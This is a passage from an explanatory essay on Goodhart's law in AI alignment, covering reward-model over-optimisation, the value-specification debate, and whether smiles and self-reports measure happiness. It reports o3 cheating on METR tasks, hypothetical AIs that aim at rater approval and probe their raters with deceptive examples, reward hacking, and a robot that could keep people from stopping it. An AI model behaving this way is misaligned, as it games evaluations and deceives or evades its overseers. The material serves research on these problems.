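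These experiments are good evidence against the idea that a skilled system will have the goal its makers intended. They are weaker evidence about Bensinger's claim, because the CoinRun agent had no representation of its makers or their intentions. The case of o3 is more relevant to that claim, because o3 cheated on METR's tasks and described the cheating as not what the user wanted.

### Managers who pursue the measure

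People can understand an aim and still lose sight of it. A company that wants satisfied customers may track satisfaction with a survey score. Its managers can explain what the score is for, but some will work on raising the score itself, perhaps by asking customers for top marks. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, use the term surrogation for managers acting as though a measure were the strategic aim it stands for.

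Two experiments supported the predictions that surrogation is most common when a manager's pay depends on a single measure of the aim and less common when it depends on several. The proposed explanation draws on attribute substitution, the psychological theory that people faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, "Did the score go up?" is much easier to answer than "Are our customers satisfied?"

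In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), Choi and colleagues tested whether involving managers in the strategy would reduce surrogation. Managers who chose the strategy showed less surrogation, but the researchers were surprised not to find that deliberating about the strategy reduced it. This suggests that thinking about an aim is not enough to keep people working towards it, and that having chosen it may matter more.

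This only partly supports Bensinger. Choi and colleagues describe managers who don't fully appreciate that a measure is a stand-in, which is closer to confusion than to knowing and not caring. Pay also complicates the comparison, since a manager can understand the strategy perfectly and still want the bonus.

### What language models changed

Bensinger's argument about timing assumed that an AI would learn what people mean only after its makers had fixed its goal. But language models learned much of what people mean before their goals were fixed. In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett used OpenAI's GPT-4 as an example to argue that this should make people at MIRI more optimistic.

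One of Barnett's targets was Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which imagines a machine called the Outcome Pump that brings about any outcome its user defines. The user's mother is trapped in a burning building, so the user asks for her to be far from the building's centre but doesn't specify that she should be alive. The machine also has a Regret Button, and it avoids any future in which the user presses it. An unpressed button usually indicates that the user has no regrets, but in the essay it stays unpressed because a burning beam kills the user before they can reach it.

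GPT-4 would not take the user's wish so literally. Its answers took into account that people want their mothers rescued alive and unhurt, it answered ethical questions sensibly, and it mostly did what users intended. Barnett inferred that models would soon judge whether an outcome was good about as reliably as an ordinary person, and that people could then use those judgments as the scoring function for another AI. He divides the problem into writing down a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones and getting an AI to pursue what that function describes. On his reading, MIRI had presented both parts as hard, and the first now looked easier.

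Barnett's claim is about a function that people can consult. That requires more than an AI that understands people's values, because such an AI could lie about them. He does not claim that MIRI expected AIs never to understand human values, that GPT-4 cares about them, that anyone has completely solved the problem of specifying values, or that making AI safe is easy.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He distinguished an AI's predictive model, which contains whatever helps it predict, from its preferences, which determine what it does. In his view, the complexity of human wishes matters because complicated things are harder to put into the preferences, even when they are already in the predictive model. He saw little hope in using a language model's predictions of how people talk about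 morality to direct a superintelligence.

The evidence about what MIRI used to think is mixed. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", meaning that examples cannot fully convey a category such as "good", which supports Barnett. But by "good" Yudkowsky meant something like what people would conclude after much more knowledge and reflection, and GPT-4's answers to everyday questions don't show that it knew what those conclusions would be. Someone on MIRI's side of the debate conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected AI to become so good with language before it matched humans at science.

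Nate Soares of MIRI objected to Barnett's standard of success. An AI can easily know what to do when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, but Soares thinks the hard part is naming something that stays good when a very powerful system optimises for it. He recalled Yudkowsky describing an AI that is unsure whether its goal is what people value or what they give a thumbs-up. It could find out by constructing an example that looks good to people but isn't, and seeing how they rate it. Ordinary ethical questions rarely include such examples, so good answers to them don't show which of the two goals an AI has.

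Barnett answered that if ordinary people can pick out what is worth optimising for, GPT-4 could nearly do so too. He asked Soares to name a task of this kind that humans could do but models still could not by, say, 2028. Soares replied that ordinary people cannot pick this out directly, but that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly, for instance by having the AI work out what humanity would want after long reflection. He thought that specifying values would not be so hard if this approach worked, and that most of the difficulty lay in getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal at all.

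Another critic compared Barnett's idea to a program that phones a stranger and asks what is good, which would also be short but wouldn't solve much. Others pointed out that this comparison understates what language models can do. A stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, while a model can have the same information as the AI and judge every decision the AI makes.

Barnett seems right about ordinary cases. Makers no longer need to list everything people want from a rescue. But a function that matches human judgement will also match many human errors. If an AI searches for outcomes that score well on the function, it may find scenes that score well for the same reasons they would fool a person.

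The claim that a model predicts human preferences without sharing them also needs evidence. Some of Barnett's defenders asked how anyone could know this about GPT-4, since it acted on those preferences when it followed instructions. If no behaviour could count as evidence that a model cares, people can't use the claim that it doesn't care to predict what it will do.

### The molecular smiley face again

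The alignment researcher Alex Turner made a related criticism of *Magical Categories* about 16 years after Yudkowsky wrote it. In the essay, Yudkowsky had mocked the idea of creating a chess player by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves. A reader noted that networks trained on chess games now play well, but thought this did not affect the essay's point. Turner thought it did, because simple words and examples had turned out to convey far more than Yudkowsky expected.

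Turner also asked a language model about the molecular smiley face, and it gave the right answer. He added that counting all the categories that fit some examples is little help in predicting which one a neural network will learn. His objection is sound, because real networks recognise new human smiles far better than the counting would lead us to expect. The language model's rejection of the molecular smiley face is weak evidence that networks' inductive bias need not go wrong on unusual cases either.

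Another reader replied that the model's training had rewarded answers that raters liked. Raters like the right answer to this question, so a model aiming only at their approval would also give that answer.

Suppose we give Turner's test to a model and begin with three equally likely explanations of how it works: it never learned what people count as a smile, it learned this and aims at what people value, or it learned this and aims at approval. Suppose also that the model would answer correctly 10% of the time under the first explanation and 99% of the time under each of the other two. After one correct answer, the probability of the first explanation falls from 33% to about 5%. The other two rise to about 48% each, and they will stay equally likely however many more questions of this kind we ask.

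So Turner's test is evidence that a network can learn the category, but it doesn't show which goal the model has. Turner's defenders pointed out that the reply also assumes, without proof, that training on approval produces a model that aims at approval. They could also say that "answers raters like" is itself a complicated human category. If examples were as poor a guide as *Magical Categories* suggests, the model should have learned some strange substitute for that category and failed on new questions.

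### How exact does the goal have to be?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took up this question in late 2025, shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic, in a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that training gives AIs a tangle of strange drives that happen to produce good behaviour during training but will lead to catastrophe once the AIs are powerful enough.

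Carlsmith thinks the drives may be less strange than that, partly because language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness from human writing before developers train them to behave in particular ways. Evolution could not give early humans the goal of maximising their descendants' genes, because they had no such concept. Training can build on an AI's existing concept of honesty, though the AI may still not be honest.

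Carlsmith also argues that a somewhat wrong concept can be good enough. An AI might care about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. Honest people also disagree about what counts as honest in bizarre situations, but they can still trust each other in most new ones. In his view, the difference matters only if the AI will meet a case where it leads to disaster. He complains that the book mostly shows that an AI's motives won't carry over perfectly to new situations, which is a much weaker claim than that disaster will follow.

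How the AI uses the concept matters too. Recognising a cat in a new photograph takes a less exact idea of cats than producing the most cat-like image possible, because the second task involves searching for extremes. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions and reject certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, and to avoid building AIs that reshape the world around a long-term goal of their own. An AI that maximises smiles has a reason to wire people's faces into smiles. An AI that does some other job and rejects any plan that would make people miserable could work with a fairly crude idea of misery. This resembles Loosemore's check, which every action had to pass.

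Carlsmith accepts that people will want some AIs to pursue long-term aims, such as making money over ten years, and that these aims will make a flawed check for honesty more likely to fail. Suppose an AI's check wrongly passes one dishonest plan in 1,000. If the AI considers a single dishonest plan, it will almost certainly reject it. If it searches through a million dishonest plans for one that makes more money, about 1,000 will pass, and it has a reason to choose one of them. Giving honesty more weight won't make the AI reject a plan it wrongly counts as honest, and too much weight could make the AI too cautious to be useful.

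For this reason Carlsmith also wants to limit what AIs can do, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on the strange motives of AIs smarter than humans. But he thinks people should learn from good behaviour in unfamiliar situations as well as from bad. If future AIs follow instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of 2025, he expects them to do a lot of useful work, including research on making later AIs safe.

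His comparison with recognising cats is most convincing for AIs that don't search for exceptions. Unlike an image classifier, which is given its photographs, an AI with a long-term aim chooses the plans that it then checks.

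## Why does pursuing an indicator weaken its link to the value?

An AI that searches for a high score on an indicator tends to select an atypical result. Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 answers to a question and shows the user the one its reward model scores highest. That answer is probably better than average, but also more likely than the others to contain something the reward model overrates. The correlation between score and quality in ordinary answers may therefore be a poor guide to the quality of the selected answer.

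### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. In regressional Goodhart, a high score reflects luck as well as the value. If a researcher picks the people who report the highest life satisfaction, many will be very happy, but some will have answered on an unusually good day, so the group will be less happy than its answers suggest.

In extremal Goodhart, the highest scores on the indicator lie outside the range where people observed its relationship to the value. Lowering high blood pressure usually makes a patient healthier, but a patient whose blood pressure keeps falling will eventually faint. The relationship can fail outside the observed range because the AI's makers fitted too simple a rule to limited data, or because the relationship itself changes beyond a certain point.

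In causal Goodhart, someone raises the indicator by a route that doesn't affect the value. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour long answers. Padding an answer then raises its score without improving it. (In medicine, a treatment can even improve a biomarker that tracks health while harming the patient, which researchers call the surrogate paradox.)

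In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different aims exploits the indicator. If a company's head office judges how happy its staff are by how much they smile, a branch manager who wants a good report can order everyone to smile during inspections.

Regressional and extremal Goodhart can arise just from selecting among things that already exist, whereas causal Goodhart requires changing something. For example, picking the longest answers from an ordinary set will still tend to find informative ones, but telling a chatbot to write more may not make its answers more informative.

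*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful, and that the regressional category doesn't resemble Goodhart's original law. The second objection seems historically correct, since Goodhart was describing what happened after central banks acted on an indicator. But regressional Goodhart affects every imperfect indicator, and its mathematics is a useful baseline for the more harmful cases.

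### The regressional case

Let $V$ be the value, $X$ the error and $U=V+X$ the indicator. Suppose $V$ and $X$ are independent and each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero. We want to find the average value among cases where the indicator equals $u$.

To find it, look for a number $k$ that makes the remainder $V-kU$ uncorrelated with $U$. Because $V$ and $X$ are independent, the covariance of $V$ and $U$ is just $\operatorname{var}(V)$, and the variance of $U$ is $\operatorname{var}(V)+\operatorname{var}(X)$. So $k$ must satisfy

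$$\operatorname{var}(V)-k\,[\operatorname{var}(V)+\operatorname{var}(X)]=0.$$

With normal distributions, the remainder is then independent of $U$, so its average is zero whatever the score. That leaves $ku$ as the expected value:

$$E[V\mid U=u]=u\cdot\frac{\operatorname{var}(V)}{\operatorname{var}(V)+\operatorname{var}(X)}.$$

If the value and the error have equal variances, the fraction is one half, and a score of 3 predicts a value of 1.5 and an error of 1.5. A score of 4 predicts a value of 2, so the higher-scoring option is still the better bet, even though its value will probably be lower than its score.

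*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this form of Goodhart's law is the easiest to correct for, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. When some scores are more reliable than others, the correction can change which option ranks highest. Suppose the value has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. An answer that scores 3 with an error variance of 1 has an expected value of 1.5, while an answer that scores 2.4 with an error variance of 0.25 has an expected value of 1.92.

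The link between indicator and value weakens among the highest scores. When the value and the indicator's error have equal variances, the correlation between score and value is 0.71 across all cases but only about 0.30 among the top 1% of scores, because those scores differ little. Yet the average value in that top 1% is about 1.9 standard deviations above the overall average. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this pattern "benign" because the value keeps rising even as the correlation falls towards zero.

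They also allow the value and the error to be correlated. If their covariance is $c$, the fraction becomes

$$\frac{\operatorname{var}(V)+c}{\operatorname{var}(V)+\operatorname{var}(X)+2c}.$$

This is negative only when $c$ is below $-\operatorname{var}(V)$. The indicator is then negatively correlated with the value from the start, so nobody would adopt it. So if everything is normally distributed, an indicator that helps in ordinary cases keeps helping at the extremes, and the more serious failures happen only if something else goes wrong.

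### When huge errors are not rare enough

The error may be heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth is distributed this way, but human height is not, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person.

Suppose half of a chatbot's answers are good, with a value of 1, and half are bad, with a value of 0. We keep only answers whose score exceeds some minimum. The table compares a normal error with a standard deviation of 1 to a heavy-tailed error that exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^3$, for $x$ of 1 or more.

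| Minimum score | Share of good answers, normal error | Share of good answers, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 87% | 89% |
| 5 | 99% | 66% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 51% |

To score above 5, a bad answer needs an error above 5, while a good answer needs an error above only 4. With normal errors, an error above 5 is about 110 times rarer than one above 4, so nearly all the answers that pass are good. With the heavy-tailed error, errors above 100 are almost as common as errors above 99, so being good hardly improves an answer's chance of scoring above 100. Selection then helps at first, but very strict selection is little better than choosing at random.

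Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. As the minimum score $t$ rises without limit, $E[V\mid V+X\ge t]$ approaches $E[V]$, the average with no selection at all, under these conditions:

- The value $V$ and the error $X$ are independent.
- $V$ has a finite average.
- $X$ is "subexponential". For very large $x$, the sum of two independent errors is twice as likely to exceed $x$ as a single error is, because a huge total nearly always comes from one huge error.
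- Extreme values are sufficiently rarer than extreme errors: for some $p>1$, the ratio $t^p\Pr(V>t)/\Pr(X>t)$ approaches zero.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for this, since the selected cases are no worse than average. They are better than average if $X$ has a thin tail. Their average value grows without limit when $V$ and $X$ are independent, $V$ has a finite average but no upper limit, and $\Pr(X>t+1)/\Pr(X>t)$ approaches zero as $t$ increases.

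Heavy tails can also defeat a common safeguard. Developers often penalise a chatbot during training for moving far from the original model, as measured by KL divergence. But a chatbot could behave as before 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise give an answer that the reward model overrates by 10,000 points. Its average reward would rise by about 10, although its answers would have hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that, when the reward is heavy-tailed, some policies get arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL penalty. They don't prove that training would find these policies.

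Kwa and colleagues also tested two reward models. The scores looked roughly normally distributed for text written by a language model, though one reward model's scores on random text were harder to interpret. This suggests that heavy tails don't explain the over-optimisation that other researchers have measured in reward models. They think a more likely explanation is that the errors depend on the value.

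### When bad options have the largest errors

Even an error with thin tails can weaken the link between the indicator and the value if the error depends on the value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error is normally distributed and averages zero, but occurs only in answers of middling value. If these errors vary more than the value does, nearly all of the very highest scores go to middling answers.

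*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies a system that generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose that rewards for correct answers are normal with average $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and those for wrong answers are normal with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with $n$ and later falls. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

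$$n^\star=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right).$$

If correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.25, this happens at about 3,000 answers. If the wrong answers' standard deviation is 1.5, it happens at about 7. A reward model can therefore score correct answers higher on average and still become misleading after a modest amount of selection.

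Pursuing an indicator can also push the value well below average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the value can fall without limit if the worst outcomes have the heaviest-tailed errors. This can happen even when the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of value.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the danger with a simulated recommendation algorithm. Their indicator of user satisfaction underestimated how strongly users would become addicted to content they had already seen. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the indicator had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. But the version that did best on the indicator scored 986 for true satisfaction, while the best available version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang caution that such a simple model isn't compelling evidence about real systems.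 It does show that, even with a correlation of 0.8, the option that scores highest on an indicator can be far from the best option.

### Indicators that leave something out

An indicator may also measure part of what people care about accurately and ignore the rest. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a robot that changes the world to raise such an indicator. They assume that:

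- People care about several features of the world and always prefer more of each.
- The features compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum.
- The indicator increases with some of the features but ignores at least one.
- The robot continues until the indicator is as high as the resources allow, or rises without limit if there is no highest level.

If the world settles into a final state, every ignored feature will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a measured feature. That would raise the indicator, so the state would not be final.

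For example, suppose users want a chatbot's answers to be friendly and accurate, and the total value is friendliness $f$ plus accuracy $a$. Neither can go below zero, and limited effort means that $f^2+a^2$ cannot exceed 100. The raters notice only friendliness. If the chatbot starts out accurate but curt, training changes it like this:

| Friendliness | Accuracy | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.80 | 11.80 |
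| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first the training helps, because friendliness rises a lot while accuracy falls only a little. After the second row, the loss of accuracy outweighs each gain in friendliness, and the chatbot ends up worse than it started.

The damage stops there only because accuracy can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the conditions under which the total can fall without limit. At least one ignored feature must be able to go low enough, and, for any level of value, the achievable states at or above it must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to something impossible or undesirable. Suppose that answers can be harmfully wrong, so that accuracy can be negative, and that the limit on effort is $e^f+e^a\le 20$. Cutting accuracy from 0 to −10 then gains only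 about 0.05 of friendliness, but a system that maximizes only friendliness will still do it.

In the same model, an incomplete indicator can be useful if it contains the features that add the most value per unit of resource. In the first row of the table, that is friendliness, which adds about five times as much as accuracy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a robot that wastes nothing will then improve things, as long as it makes only a small change. In the second row, the two features add equal value per unit of resource, so people should change the indicator or stop the robot. This works only if they notice in time and the robot doesn't prevent them from acting.

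Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a similar result by adapting an economic model of workers with several tasks. They prove from five assumptions that an optimised AI agent will put too little effort into qualities its evaluation doesn't cover. They expect this to get worse as agents gain more tools, because the tools can combine in far more ways than evaluators have the resources to check.

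### How capable does the system have to be?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares two robots that know nothing about what people want. One acts at random, so it probably falls over and does little harm. The other is extremely capable and pursues an arbitrary goal, so it may rearrange the whole world to suit it. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about their preferences. But it also proves that limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

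An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how limited optimisation can help. A chatbot gives one of three answers to a question:

| Answer | Probability | Quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The correlation between reward and quality is about 0.88, but the worst answer, C, has the highest reward. If the chatbot generates one answer, the average quality is 0.74. If it generates four and keeps the one with the highest reward, the average rises to 0.84, because the four usually include A and rarely include C. If it generates 100, C appears in about 87% of the batches and the average falls to 0.47.

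### Errors that do no harm

The size of the error matters less in training than one might expect. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient, a standard method of training by reward, and finds that some errors in the reward are harmless or even useful.

In the simplest version of their model, training promotes each answer in proportion to its probability multiplied by how far its reward exceeds the current average. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and all the others have a reward of −1. The average reward is then −0.8, so training promotes the mediocre answer with a strength of 0.10 × 1.6 = 0.16 and the best one with only 0.01 × 1.8 = 0.018. The AI may soon give the mediocre answer nearly every time, and learning then becomes very slow.

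If the reward wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, training moves straight towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. Their proofs use a single prompt, a simplified model and exact calculations of each training step, but they found a similar effect when they trained a real language model to follow two instructions at once. When one instruction was much easier, giving half credit for each sometimes taught the model only the easy one, while giving credit only for following both could teach it both.

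Their analysis also finds that errors are usually harmless when they affect answers with below-average rewards, or answers that the model rarely gives. The second finding is compatible with the heavy-tailed case, where rare answers cause all the harm, because Shang and colleagues keep every reward between −1 and 1, while Kwa and colleagues let rewards grow without limit. The second finding also applies to a fixed amount of training. The longer the training lasts, the rarer the overrated answers have to be for the errors to stay harmless.

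Developers could therefore cap the reward, which rules out heavy tails, and stop training early. But Kwa and colleagues point out that a trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one. It is also hard to know when to stop training, because developers can't easily tell which errors in the reward model matter. Shang and colleagues devised measures of reward-model accuracy that ignore some of the harmless errors. These measures usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but their correlation with those results was still below 0.4.

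## How well do smiles and reported satisfaction indicate happiness?

People smile more when they are happy, and people who report high satisfaction tend to have better lives by other measures. Both links are weaker than everyday experience suggests.

### What a smile reveals

The machine Hibbard proposed in 2001 would have learned to recognise happiness partly from faces. Psychologists test how well faces indicate emotions by making people feel an emotion, for example with a film clip, and recording which facial muscles move. For happiness, they expect a Duchenne smile, in which the lips turn up, the cheeks rise and the corners of the eyes wrinkle.

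*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviews research on facial expressions of happiness and five other emotions. It reports an analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, in which the expected expression appeared in 22% of emotional episodes on average, ranging from 11% to 35% for single emotions. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) found an average of 13% when counting only complete expressions and 23% when including partial ones. The strength of the feeling correlated with the strength of the expression at 0.30. These averages cover all six emotions, so they are only a rough guide to smiles.

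People who win a fight often don't give the expected smile. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo winners, in which 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 gave a Duchenne smile. Interacting with the audience predicted the smile better than the winner's reported happiness did.

It's harder to find out how often people smile without being happy, because most studies don't report it, but there are plenty of examples. *Smiling in Pain* notes that the muscle that pulls up the corners of the lips is often active in people who are in pain. In *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences*, speakers on video calls reported much more joy when researchers tried to make them joyful than when researchers tried to make them angry, but the joy on their faces did not differ significantly. Smiles that wrinkle the eyes, called Duchenne smiles, don't prove happiness either. The British Psychological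 Society describes a study in which 96 students acted out real and fake pleasure, and 31% of the "real" smiles were Duchenne smiles, compared with 24% of the "fake" ones.

The missing figure, how often people smile when they are not happy, matters a lot. Suppose someone is happy half the time and smiles in 35% of their happy moments. If they also smile in 10% of their other moments, seeing a smile raises the probability that they are happy from 50% to 78%. If they smile in 25% of their other moments, it rises only to 58%. The absence of a smile is weaker evidence, lowering the probability only to 42% in the first case and 46% in the second.

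### The case for a closer link

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, read the same data differently. They point out that the association Durán and Fernández-Dols found is up to 1.5 times the size of the average effect in social psychology. They also object that the main analysis of happiness left out studies of amusement and studies that compare the same person at different moments.

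The second omission could matter because some people's faces move much more than others'. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* studied competitive tennis matches and found that the strength of players' good feelings after winning a point correlated at 0.58 with the strength of their positive expressions, when each player was compared only with themselves. An older paper, *The Duchenne smile* (1990), found that people watching films alone gave more Duchenne smiles during the pleasant ones, and that these smiles, unlike others, were related to the positive emotions they reported.

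The two sides are partly answering different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that emotions affect facial expressions. But it means that differences in feeling account for only about 9% of the variation in expression, which is far too little to judge from a face whether a particular person is happy.

Facial expressions are more informative about feelings when averaged over many people. For *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), Cowen, Brooks and colleagues collected 45,231 recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos. The average expression in response to a video predicted the average feeling, with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Predictions from one person's face were only modestly accurate. So a system could learn from many faces which videos people enjoy and still be wrong about many of the viewers.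 The researchers had told participants to use their faces expressively, which probably strengthened the link between expression and feeling. Cowen works at Hume AI, which develops AI for reading emotional expression.

Not all good feelings involve smiling, either. In *More than just smiling*, Manokara, Teulings and colleagues (2026) filmed 163 Dutch speakers as they recalled times when they had felt each of 22 positive emotions. Smiling was a distinctive feature of eight, including elation. Nine others were distinguished by other movements, such as a turn of the head for interest and a raised chin for determination. The remaining five, including admiration, had no distinctive expression. The study compared positive emotions with each other, so it doesn't show that interested people never smile. But a system rewarded for smiles would have a reason to give people more elation and less interest.

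The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as images of their faces, at work and in education. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes exceptions for medical and safety purposes. Recital 44, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, expresses serious concern about the scientific basis of such systems. It lists three shortcomings that Barrett and colleagues also found in the research: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Under Recital 18, software is an emotion recognition system if it infers happiness from a smile, but not if it only detects the smile.

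### Asking people directly

To find out whether a smiling person is happy, researchers need a measure of happiness other than the smile. Barrett and colleagues found no bodily or brain measurement that reliably identifies an emotion, so most studies compare faces with what people report feeling. The evidence about smiles therefore depends largely on self-reports, which are also an indicator of happiness.

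Surveys of happiness often ask about life as a whole. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks people how satisfied they are with their life nowadays, from 0 to 10. The Gallup World Poll asks them to imagine a ladder with steps from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible life, and to choose the step they are on. The psychologist Ed Diener's Satisfaction With Life Scale adds up how strongly people agree with five statements, such as that their life is close to their ideal.

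Reported satisfaction carries information about happiness. When Leann Schneider and Ulrich Schimmack pooled 44 samples in 2009, people's ratings of their own wellbeing had an average correlation of 0.42 with ratings by others who knew them. Cronbach and Meehl looked for this kind of agreement in a good test. In long-running German surveys that question the same people every year, reported satisfaction drops when people lose a job, become disabled or lose a spouse. The answers are moderately stable. Alan Krueger and David Schkade asked 229 women the same question two weeks apart and found a correlation of 0.59 between their two answers.

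Some of that instability comes from the survey itself. In a 1988 experiment, Fritz Strack and colleagues asked students how happy they were and how often they went on dates. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but had a correlation of 0.66 when the dating question came first. Later research found that such effects are usually small. In one exception, the economist Angus Deaton found that Americans put themselves more than half a step lower on Gallup's ladder if the interviewer had just asked them about politics, a bigger drop than the worst of the 2008 financial crisis had caused.

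People also want to make a good impression, so they often report more satisfaction to an interviewer than on a form they fill in alone. A similar motive could affect how they rate an AI system.

People also adapt to their circumstances. In 1978 Philip Brickman and colleagues compared 22 lottery winners with 22 people who had not won. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.00 on average and the others at 3.82, which was not a significant difference. Twenty-nine people paralysed in accidents averaged 2.96, which is clearly lower but still above the middle of the scale. If a paralysed person's feelings have really recovered, a high score reports those feelings accurately, but it may still be a poor guide to everything else the person has lost.

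Finally, people can change how they use the scale. Someone who has spent a month in hospital may call an ordinary week an 8 when they used to call it a 6. We can't tell from the number alone whether they enjoy the week more or have only changed what they mean by an 8.

### A rising score and an unchanged life

Suppose a warehouse worker answers Gallup's ladder question by comparing her life with the best and worst lives she thinks possible for her. If her life is worth $q$ by her own reckoning, the worst possible life $w$ and the best possible life $b$, her answer is

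$$r = 10\times\frac{q-w}{b-w}.$$

At first she hopes to become a nurse, and her best possible life includes nursing. With $q=60$, $w=0$ and $b=100$, she answers 6. Then the local nursing college closes and she gives up the idea. Her job, health and friendships stay the same, so $q$ is still 60, but the best life she can now imagine is worth only 75, so her answer rises to 8.

A government that judged its policies by this score would count the closure as a success. A statistician might try to correct the error by asking her to rate her old life again on the new scale. If she now rates it 8 as well, the comparison shows no improvement.

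But suppose she says she really is more satisfied, because she no longer spends her evenings wishing she were somewhere else. Then the score may contain no error. Better statistics can't settle whether it does, because the answer depends on what makes a life go well.

### Four theories of wellbeing

Philosophers often use "happiness" for a state of mind and "wellbeing" for whatever makes a life good for the person living it. They have four main theories of wellbeing:

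- **Hedonism:** a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain.
- **Life-satisfaction theory:** it goes well if the person judges it favourably by their own standards.
- **Desire theory:** it goes well if the person gets what they want, or what they would want if they were well informed.
- **Objective-list theory:** some things, such as friendship, knowledge and achievement, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them.

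A hedonist asks whether the worker's evenings are more pleasant. A life-satisfaction theorist can accept the 8 she reported if it is her sincere judgement. Most desire theorists would say that losing an unfulfilled desire is not as good as fulfilling it. An objective-list theorist sees no gain unless peace of mind is on the list, and may see a loss because the worker has given up the chance of a more skilled career.

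Robert Nozick's experience machine, a thought experiment from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, shows the difference between the theories more clearly. The machine can give people any experiences they like. Someone in its tank could believe that they were writing a great novel or making a friend, and it would feel exactly like the real thing. Nozick thought most of us would refuse to plug in, because we want to do these things and not just have the experience of doing them.

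Hedonism implies that life in the tank is better if it is more pleasant. A simple life-satisfaction theory also implies that it is better, because the person in the tank is delighted with the life they think they have. The philosopher L. W. Sumner avoids this conclusion by requiring that satisfaction be informed and autonomous. The tank is a failure under desire theory for anyone who wants to write a real novel. It is also a failure under objective-list theories that include achievement or real friendship.

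Refusing to plug in is weaker evidence against hedonism than it first appears. Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they had been in such a machine all along and could now leave. When they knew nothing about their life outside, only about half chose to leave. People may therefore refuse to plug in partly because they don't want to give up a familiar life. Hedonists can also reply that people sometimes choose what is worse for them. Even so, the students who would have left for an unknown life seem to have wanted something besides pleasant experiences.

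### Adaptive preferences

The worker who gave up on nursing may have what philosophers call an adaptive preference, one that has shrunk to fit what a person can get. Jon Elster compared this to the fox in the fable who can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour.

The economist Amartya Sen thought this made reports of satisfaction especially misleading among the very poor. He cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after a severe famine, in which 48.5% of widowers but only 2.5% of widows described their health as poor or indifferent. Sen thought the widows were worse off and had learned not to expect good health. A policy guided by these answers would have given the widowers priority for medical care.

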